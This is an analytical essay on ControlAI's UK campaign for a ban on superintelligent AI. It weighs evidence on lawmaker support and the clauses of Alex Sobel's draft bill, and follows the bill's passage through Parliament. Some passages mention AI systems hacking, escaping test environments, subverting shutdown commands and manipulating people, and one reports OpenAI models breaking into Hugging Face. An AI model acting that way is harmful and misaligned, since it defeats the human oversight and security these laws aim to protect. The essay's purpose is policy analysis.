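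lgonza concludes that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The evaluation can't support that conclusion, because it contains no budget and no estimate of how much a signature reduces the risk. Its own list of limitations is more careful. It says that signatures are not the same as policy, that some lawmakers might have reached similar views anyway, and that nobody can yet separate the merits of the plan from ControlAI's skill in carrying it out.

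### Did ControlAI start from zero contacts?

By December 2024, ControlAI already had parliamentary contacts from its deepfakes campaign, which had ended six months earlier. The evaluation wrongly states that ControlAI began that month with none, and adds that it had "no insider help whatsoever". Of the 63 lawmakers that ControlAI lists as supporters of a ban on deepfakes, 22 are also on its superintelligence list, including Lord Browne, Lord Fairfax, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron, Alex Sobel and Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP. Seven of the 11 peers who signed the first statement also signed the second.

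These 22 people make up less than a fifth of the superintelligence list, so most of the supporters on it were new recruits. Many of the MPs who had signed on deepfakes, such as Harriet Harman and Miriam Cates, left the Commons at the 2024 election. An earlier signature also doesn't prove that ControlAI's staff knew the signatory well or had ever discussed extinction with them.

But the earlier supporters account for much of what the campaign has achieved beyond collecting signatures. Fairfax secured the January debate, and three of the other speakers had also signed in support of the deepfakes campaign. Browne wrote the commentary for RUSI. Sobel introduced the bill, after working with ControlAI on an amendment in March. A group that copied the plan without earlier supporters among lawmakers might gain signatures just as fast but wait longer for a debate or a bill.

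ControlAI helped Fairfax with a speech, but his interest in the subject is also much older than the organisation. He told the Lords that he had first spoken about the dangers of AI in his twenties, and again two years before the January debate.

The evaluation also says ControlAI lacked existing public support for its cause. But ControlAI's own YouGov poll in October 2023 had found that 60 per cent of British adults favoured a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI. Few of those people were writing to their MPs about it, so the evaluation is right that there was little pressure from voters. An adviser could still tell a nervous MP that most of their constituents probably supported such a treaty.

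### What the signatures prove

The main challenge to ControlAI's claims of success came in the comments on Alfour's post. One commenter counted 35 of the Commons' 650 MPs among the 112 supporters and doubted that this was impressive. He pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a critical motion on another AI issue that month, so a number of MPs were apparently ready to sign something against AI. He then searched for public remarks by five of the 35, chosen at random. Ben Lake had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing on AI or comments on deepfakes, sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, and data centres' effect on the climate.

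Five MPs are a tiny sample, and a quick search could miss a question in committee or a letter to a minister. But the commenter was right to ask whether MPs do anything about superintelligence after they sign. He asked whether any MP treated an AI takeover as one of their five main issues, and nobody named an MP who did.

He was equally unimpressed by the debates, noting that the Lords debate five to ten subjects every working day and that the House has little power. Debates do at least make ministers answer in public. In January two members thanked ControlAI for its help, so its involvement in the debates is better documented than anything it claims about Bletchley. The minister, Lord Leong, offered no bill and doubted that a single law could cover all of AI.

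The commenter argued more broadly that incremental work might achieve more. His examples were better tests of AI models, more support for the government's AI Security Institute, and technical research on catching AI systems that misbehave. Lake's speech had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the testing organisations whose approach Alfour dismissed. Another commenter added that politicians would find ControlAI's warnings less believable if researchers had not first tried to make AI safe and shown where they failed.

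Alfour replied that he had not written an impact report. He meant to show that experts were wrong to say politicians couldn't hear about extinction, and that many groups had avoided the subject as a result. He also argued that honesty about extinction matters morally, whether or not it is effective.

He wins the argument about the experts' prediction, but in his post he also called the results "strong direct evidence that the straightforward approach works" and said that donors who suggested other projects were suggesting things that "don't work". Those are claims about which approach does more good, so his critic was entitled to ask for evidence comparing the approaches. A count of signatures can't provide that comparison, because a testing organisation doesn't collect signatures. The moral argument doesn't provide it either, since people can be honest about extinction while working on tests.

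The head of CeSIA, a French group that also tries to raise awareness of AI risk, was more generous in the discussion and found the number of supporters impressive. Another reader thought that signing a vague statement was a "fake" political action, and that a real one would be a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour objected that this standard was easy to apply in hindsight. He said his own goal was a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the one before.

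### Evidence that would decide it

Alfour's goal is a reasonable test of the campaign because it predicts that supporters will keep doing more. The September letter is a point in his favour, since more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban seven months after his critic questioned what they believed. The next thing to look for is action that requires some sacrifice, such as voting against their party or giving up time they could have spent on another cause.

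Government policy has so far changed much less than the supporters' position. In January, Lord Leong said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by each industry's existing regulator. On 28 September, more than two weeks after the letter, the Foreign Office gave Lord Goldsmith essentially the same answer, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A binding law on the most powerful systems would give supporters what they first signed up for, but ControlAI would still have to show that its campaign had brought the law about.

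Leong told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had examined more than 30 advanced models, that its findings were strengthening safeguards, and that the government would give up to £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. These are concrete results, and the campaign has nothing similar from ministers. But none of them would stop a company determined to build superintelligence, which is ControlAI's complaint. This incremental work should also be judged by how companies respond to outside tests. If a company halted a dangerous model because of one, that would be strong evidence against the complaint, while going ahead despite a clear warning would support it.

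ControlAI could also find out how much its briefings change what lawmakers do. Its advisers can't meet everyone at once, so they could take, say, 300 lawmakers they had never contacted, invite 150 at random, and wait six months before inviting the others. If the first group raised superintelligence in parliament much more often than the second during that time, the invitations would be the likely reason, because both groups would have seen the same news. It is too late to do this cleanly in Britain, where ControlAI emailed all the lawmakers at the start, but it would still be possible in the G7 countries where ControlAI has yet to begin.

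## Turning the demand into a bill

A criminal law against superintelligence has to define the word more exactly than a statement that politicians sign, because a company needs to know before it trains a model whether its engineers could go to prison for it. ControlAI drafted its bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

The drafters had no example of superintelligence to point to or measure, because it doesn't exist yet. A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would also come too late if, as ControlAI believes, nobody could then switch it off. The law therefore has to stop work that leads to superintelligence, but companies use much of the same work to make better programming assistants and medical tools.

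### A definition without intelligence in it

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses. Clause 1 gives it three purposes: to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK, to monitor and restrict its "precursors", and to make progress towards an international ban. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which would include a spam filter that learns from its mistakes.

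Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

The definition does not mention intelligence, so a court would not have to decide whether a machine is cleverer than a person. But it covers things that few people would call superintelligent. A hacking program that could disable the army's communications might count, even if it could do nothing else. The system does not have to act on its own either, so the definition could include a weapon that a hostile state's officers control at every step.

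### What a developer could go to prison for

Clause 7 makes it a crime to work intentionally on developing superintelligence, or to be reckless about the risk of developing it. The clause also covers "facilitating" its development, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a superintelligence existed or that anyone was close to building one. Clause 9 bans deploying or operating a superintelligence.

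Facilitating includes any work designed to improve an AI's "precursor skills", which ministers would have to list in regulations. The bill requires them to include four:

- breaking into computer systems without permission
- manipulating people into actions that would seriously harm themselves or others
- obtaining enough money to pay for infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or buying dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones

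The AI must be able to do these things "independently", with people contributing little or only carrying out its instructions. To protect political speech, the drafters also specified that an AI does not count as manipulating people if it only persuades them to express an opinion.

Even so, the list covers some ordinary products. Software that trades shares by itself at a profit can obtain money, and its owners will want it to make more. The legal test for a precursor skill includes whether the skill brings a system closer to superintelligence. The owners could argue that skill at trading doesn't, and they would probably be right, but they could face a life sentence if the argument failed.

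Clause 14 bans automated AI research. *A Narrow Path* would have stopped AI from playing "a major role" in improving other AI, a phrase its critics found too vague. The bill has a better test. Research counts as automated if an AI sets or influences the research's aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Investigators could check this from a company's records. However, an engineer who approved proposals without reading them would seem to meet the approval requirement. For precursor skills, the draft excludes human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and it needs the same words here.

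The bill also reflects ControlAI's argument from Bletchley. A developer accused of intentionally working on superintelligence could not defend itself by pointing to "self-regulatory commitments", which include Responsible Scaling Policies. In recklessness cases, a court would have to consider a developer's extra precautions, but not those meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. Much of a typical scaling policy would therefore not help a developer in court.

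The makers of general-purpose models would have most reason to fear a charge of recklessness. Their next model will probably be better at hacking because it is better at programming, even if nobody designed it for hacking. A court would then presume that there was a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or took a risk that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have taken.

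### Precautions, chips and inspectors

Regulations that ministers would write under clause 13 would largely determine how much ordinary AI the bill restricts. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for using precursor skills, and manage other abilities that might improve those skills. Breaking these rules would normally be enough to prove recklessness, so following them would be a developer's best protection.

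The drafters tried to limit the burden. The rules would have to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers would have to publish their reasons for thinking the precautions would work and were no stricter than necessary. They would review those reasons at least every six months. But clause 13 requires developers to avoid material improvements in precursor skills altogether, and it's unclear how anyone could do that and keep improving a programming assistant.

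The bill would have the government monitor computing power but sets no limit on training compute, whereas Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 would have banned every model trained with more than 10^24 operations. The government would designate the most important suppliers of computing power, which would record who used their capacity, how much and, where known, why. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspected offence. This approach can't go out of date as quickly as a fixed limit, but it gives developers no clear line to stay below.

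Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system. They could also forbid the company to watch the test or keep a record of it, which is sensible because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The home secretary could issue a notice suspending the activity involved if they believed that a company was likely to break the law and add to the risk of superintelligence. They could also give emergency orders to a company that had done nothing wrong, if its AI was becoming dangerously good at one of the listed skills. Those orders would last up to six months, and ministers would have to explain any renewal to Parliament. Suspension notices would have no maximum length, and the draft creates no special right of appeal against the notices or the orders.

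### Penalties

An individual who developed, facilitated or deployed superintelligence, or who automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. A company with a turnover of £50 billion a year could be fined up to £5 billion, plus up to about £6.85 million a day.

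After a conviction for developing or deploying superintelligence, the court would have to confiscate the relevant models, data and hardware and order them destroyed, unless investigators needed them. The draft makes no exception for a cloud company that had rented out its chips in good faith.

Some faults in the draft would be easy to correct. For example, the penalty for ignoring the precautions in clause 13 refers to subsection 7, which is about ministers reviewing their own reasons, instead of subsection 9, which contains the offence. The timetable is a more serious problem. The Act would take effect three months after becoming law, but ministers would have six months to set up protections for whistleblowers and for people who report their own accidents. They would have no deadline for listing the precursor skills and automated research in regulations, so a reluctant government could leave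 much of the Act unused.

### A duty to seek a treaty

The bans would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK, so a company could train a superintelligence entirely in California without breaking this law. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". A domestic ban would therefore leave most of the danger in place, though it would affect companies that do research in the UK, such as Google DeepMind.

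Part 5 is meant to deal with this. The government would have to seek an international ban, hold a ministerial meeting at least once every six months, and report to Parliament each year. It would also have to prepare for a superintelligence emerging anywhere in the world and rehearse its plans twice a year. *Taking control* had proposed similar drills in 2023.

The duty is to seek an agreement, so a government that held all the meetings but reached no agreement would still have obeyed the law. The only foreign governments the draft names are Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A worldwide ban would achieve little without China, but the draft lets ministers decide whether to involve it.

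### The bill applied to one company

Suppose a London company wants to sell hospitals an AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in their computer networks. To build it, the company trains a free model on thousands of simulated break-ins. Another AI designs the simulations, and an engineer approves a batch every Monday. The company rents most of its chips in Virginia.

The product is clearly an AI system under clause 2, but it is harder to say whether it is a superintelligence. An AI that can break into a hospital's network might also be able to break into a police force's, and clause 3 depends on what a system can do, not what its owner intends. The prosecution would have to show that the product could cause serious damage to national security. That seems unlikely for a modest product, but the draft gives no threshold.

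The rule on precursor skills puts the company at greater risk. It is deliberately making an AI better at breaking into computers, and clause 7 rules out good intentions as a defence. Its customers have agreed to the tests, but the AI could also break into the computers of someone who hadn't. The company's best argument would be that skill at breaking into hospital networks is not a sign of approaching superintelligence. A court could reasonably decide either way.

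Whether the company has automated AI research depends on what counts as an important stage. If the weekly batch counts as one stage, the engineer approved it in advance and the company has not committed an offence under clause 14. If each exercise is a separate stage, approval of the batch may not be specific enough, and the company may have committed an offence.

Most of the computing is done in Virginia, but the management is in London. The draft counts "organisational steps" as well as computation, so the work probably falls under British law.

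A prosecutor might well choose not to prosecute such a company, but its lawyers could not promise that, and investors might fund something else. Hospitals would then lose a tool that protects them from the kind of attack the bill's supporters fear. A legal defence for authorised security work, with conditions on who could use the system, would solve much of this problem.

### Definitions based on danger and on capability

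Sobel had already proposed a legal definition of superintelligence in March 2026, in new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, which worked on the amendment with Sobel, said the definition could be the first in law. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs supported NC12, which would have let ministers shut down data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency. The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September also defines superintelligence, as reported by Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

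| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's bill | AI that can seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the authorities | Danger |
| NC12 | AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" | Danger, and the ability to act alone |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Capability or danger |

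A definition based on danger is closer to the reason for having a ban, but it is much harder to prove that an AI meets it. NC12 requires all three conditions. A court could have experts test two of them by running the AI against a copy of a police network and seeing whether it broke out of a sealed test environment. Expert witnesses would have to argue about whether the AI would upend international stability, because the court could not test that by experiment.

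Capability is easier to measure. In a Lords debate in January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko recommended a scale from Google DeepMind that compares AI with people at five levels, starting with an unskilled human. A law could name the tasks and the people to compare the AI with. The American phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability", as Cappelletti reports it, specifies neither, and computers have exceeded people at arithmetic for decades. A high score would not prove that a system was dangerous.

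The vagueness matters less in NC12 than in the bills, because a minister in an emergency has to act on a judgement, while a jury needs proof to convict. ControlAI's bill partly avoids the problem by relying on precursor skills, which experts can test. This is reasonable, but it means that a law meant to address superintelligence would depend mostly on its rules on hacking, money and automated research.

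### Ten minutes in the Commons

ControlAI published the draft on 7 September 2026, and Sobel introduced his bill the next day. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP gets up to ten minutes to argue for a new law, an opponent may reply for up to ten minutes, and the House decides whether the bill can be introduced. If the House agrees, the bill passes its first reading and the MP names a date for the second, when MPs are supposed to debate the bill's principle.

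The slot is valuable because it comes before the main business of the day, when more MPs and journalists are likely to be around. UK Parliament lists Sobel's motion between a statement on online safety and the Health Bill. But a successful motion commits the House to very little. Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025) explains that such a bill has little chance of going further unless every MP consents or the government supports it.

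Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He also told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. The appeal to sovereignty was shrewd because it gave MPs a reason to support the bill without having to accept that AI might kill everyone.

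Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without "Security". This may only be a shorter title, but Parallel Parliament notes that bills at this stage may have a title and summary without a full text. ControlAI's 42-clause draft is therefore the best guide to what Sobel wants, though MPs may not have formally received it.

### The government's refusal

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. The government said a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

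In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to change a decision his government had already announced. They also asked him to build "a coalition of the willing" to deal with the threat. The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP members, as well as Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Stan reported on 15 September that the government still opposed the bill.

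The government's phrase "not the right approach" doesn't explain its position, so its reasons have to be inferred mostly from its other statements. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but accepted that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to UK Parliament. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill and that the AI Security Institute was keeping it informed about what new models could do, according to UK Parliament. Ministers also prefer to leave most AI to the regulators of each industry. Together, this suggests that the government wants AI companies to invest in Britain and does not want to outlaw something that may never exist.

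Sobel answered some of this in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* before he introduced the bill. He quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer of the AI Security Institute, who thought the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet and said "the world should try hard to realise that plan". The uncertainty doesn't settle the matter for either side. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, a ban on it would restrict nothing, but the rules on precursors would still have restricted useful AI.

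Sobel acknowledged that his bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but he thought it would at least "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". The government has given the bill only brief attention so far, though the narrower measures it is exploring could give him a partial success. In the same article, he urged the Lords to take up the kill switch amendment that autumn. Ministers who want a measure limited to national security might find the amendment easier to accept than a ban.

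### What lawyers and critics doubt

Pinsent Masons thinks the bill is unlikely to become law, but its article describes the definition and the offences without criticising them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, criticises a similar definition in an American bill. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders's office said the ban would include systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The objection is strong if a current model can do that even occasionally.

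ControlAI's draft is less exposed to it, because having a precursor skill is not in itself an offence. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July plainly had some skill at hacking, but a British court could treat them as superintelligent only if it found that they could seriously damage national security. If OpenAI's next model was better at hacking, however, the company would have to show that it had taken the required precautions.

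### The second reading that probably never happened

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. It was twelfth of 28 private members' bills on the day's agenda. The Commons normally stops at half past two on Fridays, and the first few bills can easily use up all the time. Clerks then read out the titles of the rest, and a single MP can stop any of them by shouting "Object".

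Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs quickly putting off one bill after another with that single word, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks. A bill with the same name was in the queue again on 13 November 2026, thirteen places below Sobel's.

MPs very probably did not debate the superintelligence bill. Five of the bills above it on the list, including ones on tax reliefs and bailiffs, were still waiting for a second reading on 4 December, according to UK Parliament. MPs could have let Sobel's bill through without a debate, but the government opposed it and needed only one MP to object.

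The bill was not on the agenda for 4 December. It can return on a later Friday, but bills from MPs who won places in the annual ballot will again take priority. The Institute for Government explains that private members' bills cannot carry over to the next parliamentary session, so this one must become law before the current session ends. Without government support, it will almost certainly lapse.

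### Bills in the United States and a statement in Canada

When Sobel introduced his bill, ControlAI said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. ControlAI drafted the British bill, but its role in the American legislation is much less clear.

Sanders announced his plan on 3 September, five days before Sobel's speech, and combined the ban with his existing demand for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill he and Casar unveiled on 23 September would keep the pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers of advanced systems would then need federal approval to deploy them, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

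Miotti wrote a post titled "The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here", and ControlAI had been briefing American lawmakers, with Leahy leading its work in Washington. ControlAI plausibly had some influence, but this doesn't show that it drafted the bill or persuaded Sanders to introduce it. The general pause was Sanders's own demand and goes further than ControlAI's British bill. There is also no good evidence that ControlAI wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both American parties introduced in July. The act's name resembles the name of Sobel's amendment, but "kill switch" is a common phrase.

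ControlAI's role in Canada is easier to establish. More than 30 lawmakers backed its statement calling for an international ban when the campaign launched there in June 2026. By then, its leaders had testified to committees of both houses of the Canadian Parliament. Unlike a bill, the statement would create no offences or legal duties.
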